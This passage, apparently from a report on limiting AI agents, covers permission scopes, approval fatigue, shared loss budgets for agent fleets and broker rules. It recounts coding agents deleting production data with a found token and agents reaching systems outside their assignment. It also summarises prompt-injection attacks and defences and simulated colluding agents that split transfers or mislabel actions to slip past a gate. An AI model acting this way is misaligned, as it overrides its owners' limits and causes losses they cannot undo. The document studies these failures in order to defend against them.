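An instruction is text the model considers when choosing its next step. It probably makes a forbidden action less likely, but nothing checks the action against it. The service enforces a credential's limits by refusing any request the credential does not cover, whatever the agent has read or misunderstood. Railway's API accepted the deletion because the token was valid.

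Replit stopped the agent from writing to production. Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours but left the token's permissions unchanged, so an agent that finds a similar token today can still delete a volume. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample for him, but a company that closes for the weekend could miss a window that opens on Friday afternoon.

Railway has also blocked AI agents from running the command in its command-line tool that deletes a file from a volume, according to its documentation. A similar block for whole volumes would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent there sent its request directly to the API instead of using the command-line tool.

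None of the limits in the last two sections would have stopped either deletion. Each deletion would have used one permit from a bucket of 300, one step of a 100-step limit, and none of a $500 budget, since deleting data has no price. A rate limit can block a single deletion only if it allows zero deletions, which amounts to a scope without permission to delete.

Letting the model manage its own access looks even less reliable when someone is trying to mislead it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attacks each in two modes. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agents chose their actions one at a time and 79.05% when they planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the study attributes to their ability to follow complex instructions, including the attacker's.

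In several 2026 incidents, agents got into outside systems that were not part of their assignment, so a permission scope may also have to withstand an agent that looks for ways around it.

### How scopes work

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an app limited access to someone's account. The app requests named permissions, such as reading a calendar, and the user sees the list and agrees to it. The service then issues a token that carries only those permissions and checks every later request against them. An app with permission only to read the calendar cannot delete an event, and it never receives the user's password.

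Scopes can also restrict which resources a credential reaches. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's broadest token covers a whole account, while narrower ones cover a single workspace, or a single project and one environment within it. With a token for the staging environment, the PocketOS agent could not have reached production. But Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside apps, so a project token made to manage production domains might still have been able to delete production storage.

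*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that applies finer rules to each use of a tool by issuing a new token for every action. In its banking example, a token for sending money works for one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must have checked the account balance first, and the recipient must come from a source that the bank's policy trusts, such as the user's own request. If the recipient's account number appears only in a document the agent has read, the system refuses the payment.

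Expiry would have helped PocketOS, because a token that lasts 30 seconds is useless to an agent that finds it in a file weeks later. Expiry does little, though, once an agent holds a live token with the wrong permissions. The deletion took nine seconds, so an agent could have finished it before a 30-second token expired.

Some systems ask a person to approve irreversible steps, which only works if the agent cannot give the approval itself. Crane suggested typing the name of the volume or confirming by text message or email. An agent could easily type the name, so a text message to a person's phone is safer.

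### Why scopes are usually too wide

People have a reason to choose a token with too much access, especially when the form for creating it does not explain the difference between narrow and wide tokens. A token that is too narrow causes a visible problem the first time someone needs it for another purpose, but excess access causes no problem until something goes wrong. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made broad access the easiest choice.

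Agents on a programmer's computer can also use whatever credentials they find there. PocketOS had never given its agent the domain token, but Cursor ran on a machine where the file containing it was readable, so in practice the agent's scope included every credential stored on that machine. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that leaves no tokens on disk and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. An agent could still damage a project it has permission to change, although Abdelwahab claims that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

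The hardest problem is that nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the messaging service Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read other emails and post messages. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for wider access come from emails, and the system has to grant the one from Alice's list and refuse the attacker's.

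### Experiments with scopes enforced outside the model

In *Progent*, a language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use, such as allowing Slack messages only to the user. The system blocks any action that no rule allows. A separate, predictable program compares each proposed set of rules with the previous one. If the new set only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, someone has to approve it, even if an attacker misled the model into proposing it.

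Most experiments of this kind use AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, travel, Slack and office tools. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Researchers measure how often the attacker's action succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o agents in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 39.9% of the time. *Progent* cut the success rate to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. They configured the system to approve every request for wider access, as a careless user might. When people reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

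CaMeL, another 2025 design, plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change them. Shi and colleagues note that this requires rebuilding the agent and reduces the number of tasks it completes, though CaMeL competes with their own system.

*AgentCap* reports no successful attacks with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attack cases. Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so small differences between results mean little.

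Other 2026 experiments found very different costs. In the table, "before" means the same agent without the control.

| Control | Test | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progent*'s rules | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| List of allowed tools, written by a model | 76 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o | Over 40%, 6.5% | 67.1%, 69.7% |
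| Checks on where data came from, added to an agent that plans first | AgentDojo | 0.4%, 0% | 53.0%, 29.0% |
| Strict list of allowed payees | 20 AgentDojo banking cases, two 2026 models | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

The list of allowed tools comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). Before the agent starts, a model reads the task and removes every tool the task does not seem to need. This is simple and did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but an attacker can still misuse the remaining tools. It also works less well with some models. In *The Same Zero* (2026), the same method stopped every attack on the banking tasks with a DeepSeek model, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. The study attributes this to the model's failure to follow the filter's instructions.

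In *SPA* (2026), a check on where data came from blocked sensitive actions that relied on information from untrusted sources. This stopped about 53% of runs before they finished. Only four of the 949 attacks had succeeded without the check, so it prevented four attacks while cutting the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attack succeeded against two current models, even without a defence. A gateway that enforced a list of allowed payees still blocked seven actions that the models attempted on the attacker's behalf, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 cases, but it suggests that the attack success rate is a poor measure of whether a scope works when attacks fail even without one.

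*Bounded Agents* (2026) better tests whether a limit actually bounds an agent's actions. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model, and they inserted the attacker's action directly into 609 AgentDojo cases. Enforcement outside the model failed to stop the action in 18 cases (3%), a figure that the model's good behaviour could not have lowered.

The Replit and PocketOS cases involved no attacker. A scope checks a request the same way whether it comes from a mistake or an attack, so the protection should apply to these cases too. The figures for completed tasks may not apply to coding agents, because AgentDojo does not cover programming, where an agent often needs broad access to files and commands.

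### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. The figure was 97% by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

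Careful users can also have a high approval rate because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A better measure is how many dangerous requests people refuse. Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands throughout.

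Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that uses the classifier. Even by Anthropic's figures, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, about one in nine. That may be acceptable for commands the user can reverse, but a company with one production database would want better odds, which it can get by using a credential that can't delete the database.

People do seem to read some requests. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is longer than a single request, but it appears less often and describes what the agent intends to do. In *Progent*, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, because the program handled the rest. Requiring approval for only a few serious steps would make sense, though the reviewers in a security experiment probably read more carefully than a programmer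 facing the fiftieth request of the day.

An approval request also has to make the mistake visible to the approver. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. If Railway had sent that string to Crane's phone, he might have approved the deletion, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 lines of warnings. A message saying that the volume held his customers' live bookings would have been much harder to approve by accident.

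### What a scope cannot express

A scope defines whether an agent may take an action, but often not how much of it. In the *AgentCap* banking example, the rule protects the recipient of a payment and allows only one payment, but it sets no maximum amount. It would therefore allow a payment of $50 or $50,000 to the right person. *Progent*'s rules can set conditions on the details of an action, so they could refuse any payment above $100. This cap on size would still allow 50 payments of $100.

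Delegation makes accumulation harder to control. In *AgentCap*, an agent can give another agent a token, but the new token cannot allow more actions than the original. If a supervising agent whose token allows ten payments gives each of five workers a token for ten, every token satisfies that rule, but together the workers could make 50 payments. To prevent this, the system would also have to subtract the workers' payments from the supervisor's ten, as a limit on accumulated exposure does.

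A permitted action can do the same harm as a forbidden one. An agent without permission to delete customer records may still have permission to edit them, and it could replace every name and phone number with a blank, leaving the records in place but useless. A rule against editing would prevent this but would also stop the agent from correcting a misspelt name.

*AgentCap* addresses part of this problem by forbidding certain combinations of permissions. For example, a policy can stop an agent that has access to sensitive data from also being able to send messages outside the company. Like Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file, this blocks some legitimate work. People also make mistakes when they write these policies. When Suresh and Gao checked their own banking policy, they found a permission that no agent could ever obtain because of conflicting rules. Permissions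 that are too broad may go unnoticed for years, because they don't prompt complaints the way unusable ones do.

*AgentCap* also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious event. The agent loses permission to change data after the second event, when its score is 0.39, and the system isolates it after the third. This would limit an agent that repeatedly tests its boundaries, but a deletion like the one at PocketOS needs only one permitted request.

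For this type of harm, being able to undo changes may help more than a narrower scope. If a service keeps earlier versions of every record, its owner can restore the blanked names as easily as deleted records, without having to predict which permitted action would cause the damage. But undoing changes cannot bring back information that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

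## A simulated fleet of purchasing agents under a shared limit

Most spending caps and permission scopes apply to one agent at a time, so a company that runs fifty agents can give each a sensible limit and still lose far more than it intended if they all act together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates this problem and tests one limit shared by all the agents. The limit works like a broker's credit threshold, except that it adds up estimates of residual loss instead of face values.

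### Fifty agents and one price alert

Each simulated agent buys supplies for one product line. It may place orders of up to $50,000, and a rate limit restricts how often it orders. The agents' owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day.

The simulation divides the day into 1,000 ticks. On an ordinary tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, or about 25 purchases a day for the whole fleet. An alert about rising supplier prices then raises this chance to 5% for 50 ticks, adding about 125 purchases. If the day lasts eight hours, the burst lasts 24 minutes.

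The median order is worth about $15,000. The owner can usually recover part of that, and the simulation draws the recovered share at random, with an average of 75%. The average loss on a $15,000 order after recovery is therefore $3,750.

Buying before a price rise is sensible for each product line, so no agent does anything wrong. But 125 orders of $15,000 add up to almost $1.9 million, and nobody has approved that total.

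### The admission rule

Under the shared limit, every order passes through a gate that the agents cannot change. The gate follows these steps:

1. It works out what type of action the agent is proposing from evidence such as the tool that sent the request, and ignores any label the agent supplies.
2. It looks up a charge for that type, which is a high estimate of the residual loss. The actual loss should exceed the charge only one time in twenty. For purchases in the simulation, the charge is 52% of the order's value.
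3. It checks what the total would be on three ledgers if it added the charge. One ledger belongs to the agent, one to the workflow (the group of agents on the same job) and one to the owner.
4. If any total would exceed that ledger's budget, the gate refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge on all three ledgers at once.
5. It confirms the reservation when the order goes through, or releases it if the agent cancels.

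A $15,000 order has a charge of $7,800. If the owner's ledger is empty and the other two have room, the gate admits 32 such orders, for a total charge of $249,600. It refuses the next one because that would bring the total to $257,400.

A $250,000 limit on face value would admit only 16 of these orders, so counting residual loss against the limit instead allows twice as much business. But the owner has to rely on the estimate of that loss. If the owner could recover nothing from the 32 orders, it would lose $480,000, while a limit on face value would keep the loss under $250,000 in any circumstances.

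The gate has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step. Suppose two agents each propose a $15,000 order at the same moment, and the owner's limit has room for only one. If the gate checks both orders before it reserves money for either, both appear to fit, and together they exceed the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured 2.6 microseconds for reserving and confirming a charge, but on one machine and without saving anything to disk. A company with agents on several machines would need a slower system to keep the ledgers consistent.

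The owner could avoid a shared ledger by giving each agent a fixed share of the limit, as the SEC suggested for brokers whose customers trade at several venues. Here each share would be $5,000, less than the charge for one median order.

### What the caps and the shared budget let through

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran each version 300 times. They counted a run as an overrun if the residual loss exceeded $250,000 without anyone approving the excess. The table converts their average results into dollars.

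| Control | Number of agents | Multiple of the owner's tolerance | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps | 10 | Within the limit | Under $250,000 |
| Separate caps | 50 | 2.4 | $600,000 |
| Separate caps | 200 | 9.7 | $2.4 million |
| Separate caps | 1,000 | 48 | $12 million |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 | $120,000 |
| Breaker with instant information | 50 | 1.03 | $258,000 |
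| Breaker with a 50-tick delay | 50 | 2.2 | $550,000 |

With fifty agents, the separate caps allowed every purchase and overran in all 300 runs. The loss grows in proportion to the number of agents because the simulation keeps the owner's tolerance at $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss, so the figure of 48 partly reflects the fixed tolerance. Even with a higher tolerance, adding agents would raise the total without anyone changing an agent's cap.

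None of the 300 runs exceeded the shared budget, which puts the true overrun rate below about 1.3%. The gate charges 52% of each order's value against the limit, and the average loss is 25% of order value, so a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 25/52, or 48%, of the limit.

The breaker stops all purchases once observed losses reach $250,000. Even with instant information it overshoots slightly, because it acts only after an order has gone through. With a 50-tick delay, the burst is over before the breaker reacts, and the result is almost as bad as with separate caps. Instant information is also unrealistic for purchases, since the owner may not know for weeks how much it can recover. However, the instant breaker allows roughly twice as much buying as the shared budget, because it counts actual losses while the budget counts high estimates.

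### Splitting one purchase into many

The office agent in an earlier section got around a $200 purchase cap by paying for a printer in four parts. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) that no improvement to the check on single purchases would stop this kind of splitting, because no single purchase contains the evidence of a violation.

They also describe a company that checks a limit too early. An insurer sends applicants with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. One applicant's first document shows $210,000, which is under the limit. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody checks it again. A shared budget would have the same gap if an agent could increase an order after the gate had approved it.

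Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested splitting by having colluding agents divide a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass their separate caps. Those caps let the whole sum through, while the shared budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the gate counts the value of orders rather than their number.

The 52% charge assumes the owner will recover much of the money, which seems optimistic for a theft. If the owner recovered nothing, the $459,000 would be nearly twice its tolerance. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000.

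Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, found that splitting a large payment into small ones defeated an early version of another system that charges actions to a budget. With a budget of 500 units, the system refused a $500 refund, which it charged at 675 units. But it charged nothing for payments of up to $50, so it allowed ten $50 coupons.

Chen's remedy bases the charge on the customer's running total. The charge is 1.5 times the amount above $50, so $500 uses 675 units whether the agent pays it in one part or ten. If the system considers the coupons one at a time, some still get through, because seven use 450 units and fit the budget, while an eighth would raise the charge to 525. Chen therefore has the system calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it pays the first coupon. The system must then recognise the ten requests as a bundle in advance, which is harder if a customer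 asks for one coupon a day.

An agent can also split work by delegating it. In *Bounded Agents*, each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and cannot have a higher ceiling. If a parent has used 40% of its budget, a sub-agent starts at 40% and can use up to the remaining 60%. Like *AgentCap*'s rule for delegated tokens, this limits each chain of delegation but not the total across several chains. Limiting that total requires a common ledger.

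### The purchases the budget refuses

The shared budget allowed every routine purchase before the price alert but only about 18 (14%) of the 125 extra purchases in the burst. Once the ledger was full, the budget also blocked routine purchases for the rest of the day, including those by agents that had bought nothing during the burst.

Changing the size of the budget replaces one problem with another. A budget of $125,000 still admitted 93% of routine purchases. A budget of $500,000 admitted more of the burst, but the loss exceeded the owner's $250,000 tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

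Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to recover some of the refused work:

- Giving a workflow its own ledger, with 60% of the owner's budget, protects the others when that workflow misbehaves. The share of work another workflow completed rose from 48% to 89%.
- Allowing an approver to authorise up to 50 extra actions restored purchases after the burst to 93%. This added $75,000 of exposure, which the gate recorded separately from the ordinary budget.

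The simulation does not test whether the approver chooses well. If the approver tires of repeated requests, as people did in Anthropic's test, and accepts nearly everything, the extra allowance works as a larger budget.

An attacker who controls agents in the fleet could also stop the company's work by reserving the whole shared budget and never completing the orders. The gate therefore needs to cancel reservations that stay open too long.

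The study counts refused purchases but not what the refusals cost the owner. If prices did rise by 10% after the alert, buying the 107 refused orders later would cost about $160,000 more, which is larger than the average loss under the shared budget. A company that expects genuine bursts like this one should probably arrange extra approval in advance, so it doesn't have to choose between missing all of them and removing the limit.

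### When the charges are wrong

Accurate charges help because actions differ in how much the owner can recover. On a mix of refundable and final orders, a gate with separate charges for each type let through 1.8 times as much value as a face-value limit did. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types were more alike.

Setting charges too low is more dangerous than setting them too high. When the simulation halved every charge, the loss exceeded the limit in 32% of runs while the ledger showed nothing unusual. When it quadrupled every charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. The owner would notice that quickly and could correct it, so it makes sense to start with high charges and lower them later.

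Mislabelled actions caused the most overruns. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, the gate counted too little against the limit, $1 million went through, and 77% of runs overran. The gate should therefore assign the type itself and count anything it does not recognise at the highest rate that might apply.

The gate also has to classify requests correctly. Chen tested a command, sent through a general-purpose database tool, to delete a database table. A simple version of the system classified it as an ordinary outside action and charged 230 units instead of 1,000, so the command ran within a budget of 500. The stricter version reads the command itself before setting the charge.

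Recoveries that fall together are harder to deal with, because this can happen even when every label is correct. If all the agents order the same scarce goods and then cancel, suppliers may refuse refunds to all of them. When the simulation cut the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%, the loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. In the example with 32 orders, the loss would be $360,000, while the ledger would show $249,600. The SEC's discount for waiting orders has the same weakness in a market crash.

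Raising the charges as soon as the burst starts would solve this, but the gate has to detect the burst almost at once. With a five-tick delay, 39% of runs still overran, and a ten-tick delay was no better than having no detector. Even short delays matter because the ledger fills quickly. During the burst the agents propose about 2.5 orders per tick, with charges of about $19,500, which fills even an empty ledger in 13 ticks, or about six minutes of an eight-hour day. An owner who doubts that anyone will spot a burst so quickly could apply the higher charges all day, but the gate would then refuse more routine work.

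### Do agents really act together?

The simulation assumes that a shared trigger makes many agents buy at once. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. They found that 22% of the agents' tool calls were actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds, deletions and messages.

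Across repeated runs of the same task in τ-bench, the task largely determined which type of outside action an agent took. In AgentDojo, each group consisted of runs in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, agents took the same type of outside action in 84% of the runs in a group, and no group fell below 48%.

They conclude that agents' actions are usually correlated. The τ-bench result is weak evidence for this, because agents attempting the same task should be expected to act alike, and a company's agents normally have different tasks. The AgentDojo result is more relevant, but its categories are broad, so two agents that both send a message count as acting alike even if the messages differ. Neither benchmark measures how often a real fleet meets a shared trigger, or whether recoveries fall together when it does.

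Agents could also fail together without any shared message. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that an update to a model may change the behaviour of every agent built on it at once. They recommend monitoring the total across all customer-facing agents that share a model vendor, even if they do unrelated work. A company that runs its refund and credit agents on one model would then need a limit covering both.

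### Pricing each action against a reserve

Chen's system resembles the shared budget but concentrates on how much of the budget each action uses. It first calculates a charge based on how much worse the action could turn out than a safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. If the charge fits the remaining budget, the system reserves that amount and issues a token for that one action. Before carrying out the action, it checks that nothing it used to calculate the charge has changed. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the system takes the safe alternative or asks a person.

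Chen gave three models two database clean-up tasks and ran each combination five times. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented every loss across the 30 runs. After a refusal, the models usually tried again, making an average of 1 to 2.4 further proposals that carried a charge. In one task, the risk was that a model would delete a table that looked unused but was still needed, which carried a charge of about 6,400. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third deleted it in two.

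A budget of this kind does little to moderate a single catastrophic action. It forbids the action if the charge exceeds the budget, and otherwise one bad decision can cause the whole loss. The owner might as well use a permission scope for such actions and keep the budget for smaller ones that add up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's gate would behave the same way, because it admits any action whose charge fits within the budget.

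*The Irreversibility Budget* describes Chen's approach as protection within a single agent's run. Chen's design could cover more, since agents that share a ledger cannot spend the same reserve twice. But Chen's experiments did not put a fleet of agents on one ledger, so they do not show how the system would handle a price alert. Their strength is that real models proposed the actions, whereas each purchasing agent in *The Irreversibility Budget* is only a probability of placing an order.

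### Paying for losses afterwards

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests arranging compensation in advance. If an agent only has to deliver something, such as a report, a third party holds the customer's fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can insure the transaction. For example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a premium of $0.20 and requires the agent's provider to deposit $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays the customer up to an agreed limit.

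This reduces the customer's residual loss by moving it to the underwriter and the provider. The mistake still costs the same, but some jobs never start because the provider refuses to post collateral.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equalled the expected loss, customers insured about 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. With premiums 10% higher, the underwriter stayed solvent. When the premium was double the expected loss, customers insured only 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. An underwriter that could not recognise risky jobs lost far more than one with accurate estimates. Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating risk rather than moving the money.

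Their simulated jobs fail independently, so nothing like the price alert happens. An underwriter that insured all fifty purchasing agents would take on the owner's problem. Its payment limit applies to each job separately, so it would also need a limit on its total payments across all of them.

Insuring more agents does not remove the risk from a common cause, such as a faulty model update, that affects every insured agent at once. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), if the cause occurs with probability *q*, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent never falls below √(*q*(1 − *q*)) times the difference between the average loss in a period when the cause occurs and in a normal one.

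Suppose agents lose $100 each in a normal year and $10,000 each in a bad one, and one year in a hundred is bad. The expected loss is $199 per agent, but the standard deviation of the average loss per agent stays at about $985 even with a million agents. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers also use limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop.

### What constructed prices cannot show

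Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Xu and colleagues note that AI agents have no such record. They used written rules to estimate losses from agents' logs, and experts accepted 295 of 300 estimates unchanged. The experts' agreement suggests that the rules are reasonable, but it cannot show that the losses would occur.

The charges in *The Irreversibility Budget* are even more artificial. The simulation draws each loss from a known distribution and uses the same one to set the 52% charge, so the charge is exactly right unless the researchers deliberately change it. The simulation can show that separate caps do not limit a total and how the shared budget fails when charges are wrong, but not how wrong the charges would be for real orders. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this makes their safety results optimistic. They also left out refunds, which would free some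 of the budget, so less work may be refused in practice than they report.

Their way of setting charges has another weakness, which does not show up with purchases. The charge is a form of value at risk, so it does not count losses that happen less than one time in twenty. Suppose deleting an old file has a 4% chance of causing a $100,000 loss and otherwise causes none. The charge is zero, so the gate would admit any number of these deletions, even though two of them have a 7.8% chance of causing at least one loss. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, would give a charge of $80,000 for each deletion. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their design could use this measure instead.

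They suggest starting with high charges, testing them on records of past actions, and correcting them with receipts that show how much the owner recovered. A company that buys supplies has such receipts, but it has nothing similar for a leaked customer list, whose cost may be impossible to state in dollars. For these cases they propose separate budgets for different kinds of harm, so an owner might set one daily limit in dollars and another in customer records.

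## Who must impose the limit: brokers and payment networks

An AI agent that trades US shares through a broker already faces limits that the SEC's market access rule requires the broker to set and control. For agents that pay by card, most limits are still the user's choice, though a Bank of England employee has proposed giving regulators the power to impose them.

### Brokers that accept agents' orders

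On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents made by other companies. The service launched in beta (SiliconANGLE, *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents for trading*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that agents could place trades without a person triggering each one, but only in shares at first. The customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can use only the money deposited there (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). Customers can also revoke the agent's access instantly (Finance Magnates, *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments*).

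If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent cannot borrow or sell short, the customer can lose at most that amount. The deposit does not limit how often the agent trades, though. If buying and then selling costs 0.1% of the amount traded, an agent that does this 100 times with the whole account would lose about $190, even if share prices never moved.

Robinhood warns customers of "significant risk, including the possible loss of your entire investment", according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The market access rule would not prevent such a loss, because its credit threshold mainly protects the broker and the market from orders that a customer cannot pay for. A customer with a $50,000 account could lose all of it without exceeding a reasonable threshold, so anyone who wants to risk less has to set a lower limit.

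NinjaTrader, a futures trading platform, gives more detail about its checks. According to NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk*, its service for agents was still a beta in July 2026 and traded only simulated money. Agents' orders go through the same checks on NinjaTrader's servers as orders that customers place themselves:

1. The server checks that the account may trade the product. It refuses the order if, for example, the account is read-only or the customer has left the product off a list of those the agent may trade.
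2. The risk engine checks that the account has enough margin, then applies maximums for the order's size, the position in each contract and the total position.
3. The risk engine also applies any caps on exposure and trading volume that the customer set when connecting the agent.

NinjaTrader applies these limits to the whole account. If the account may hold ten contracts and the customer has bought six, the agent can buy only four more. Even the caps set for the agent count the customer's own positions. This keeps separate thresholds from adding up, a problem FINRA found at some brokers. However, the agent's losses also count toward the customer's loss limit, so if the agent loses money in the morning, the customer could be unable to trade in the afternoon.

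The agent's own caps do not apply to orders that only close a position, so an agent at its cap can still reduce its risk. When the server rejects an order, it returns the reason, and the agent can then send a smaller one, so the customer should assume that the agent may use the whole limit.

The service has two possible weaknesses. If the server cannot confirm an order's outcome within 15 seconds, it reports the order as failed, even though it may still be active. An agent that resends the order could buy twice as much as intended. NinjaTrader advises checking the account first, but an agent may not follow that advice. The documentation lists a command that changes the account's daily and weekly loss limits. If the agent can run that command without the customer's approval, those limits do not bind it.

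### What regulators have said about trading agents

US regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to agents. The SEC and FINRA have said that using generative AI does not change firms' obligations, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 report to brokers, warns that agents may exceed the authority their users intended to give them. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to require human oversight, and how to restrict what agents do. In January 2026, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed "trade execution agents" among the types brokers were beginning to explore. He stated in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that his observations created no new legal requirements, but InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that clear limits on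 agents' authority were becoming a basic expectation.

FINRA's suggestions are much less specific than the market access rule, since they do not state what a firm should measure or who should control the limit. The rule already covers share orders that a broker sends to an exchange, so this matters mainly for a broker's other agents, such as one that answers customers' questions or changes their account details.

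It is less clear what a broker owes a customer whose agent trades badly within its limits. On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC about this (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They pointed out that disclosures for these services may state that the broker does not control, supervise or audit the agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and what liability the agent's developer bears. They requested answers by 31 July.

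A disclaimer cannot free a broker from the market access rule, which requires the broker to control its own risk checks. A disclaimer might have more effect on duties that depend on whether the broker recommended a trade, such as the duty to act in a customer's best interest.

The letter also describes the risk that agents trained on similar data will make the same trades. If 100,000 customers each deposit $2,000 and their agents all buy shares in one small company, the orders total $200 million, though no account exceeds its limit. A broker could cap its customers' combined orders in that company, but it would not see orders sent through other brokers. The circuit breakers described earlier cover the whole market, but they act only after the price has moved.

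Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Michael Selig, chairman of the CFTC, which oversees futures, has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. On 20 August 2026 industry representatives on a CFTC advisory committee urged the agency to regulate conduct instead of particular models. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) reports that one participant wanted a responsible person or company to remain identifiable for every order, whether an AI model or a conventional algorithm produced it. The participant cited an earlier CFTC proposal on automated trading that was controversial because it involved access to firms' source code.

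A limit on orders does not require anyone to read a trading firm's code, which the firm has an interest in keeping private. Identifying the person behind each order would help enforce position limits, because those limits apply across all the accounts one person controls.

Some futures exchanges let retail customers trade without a broker, so the exchange or its clearing house, which guarantees the trades, has to enforce the limits. CFTC Chairman Michael Selig has asked staff to write rules for this arrangement, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Customers pay their maximum possible loss in advance for some contracts, so they cannot lose more than their deposits, but an agent could still lose a whole deposit on a mistaken order.

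### Limits that tighten when conditions change

A broker's threshold normally stays the same until someone changes it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes limits that depend on whether there is still good evidence that the agent can be trusted with them. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Within that ceiling, the system determines which actions the agent may take, which resources it may use, how much value or risk it may take on, which steps need a person's approval, and when its authority expires.

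For example, an agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. If prices become much more volatile, the test results no longer apply to current conditions, and the system can lower the agent's position limit, require approval for each order, or let the agent only recommend trades. Replacing the AI model can have the same effect, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

The design also handles orders approved before the limit changed. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 limit per order, and the system approves an $8,000 order that waits in a queue. The approval carries a version number, say 41. If the limit falls to $5,000 before the order leaves the queue, the version becomes 42, and the gateway rejects the order because its approval is out of date. Even a $3,000 order approved under version 41 would need a new approval.

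Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker. The software followed its rules in the chosen scenarios, but the tests do not show that those rules would prevent losses in a real market. The system must also detect when conditions have changed, and it would need a separate way to cancel orders that had already reached an exchange.

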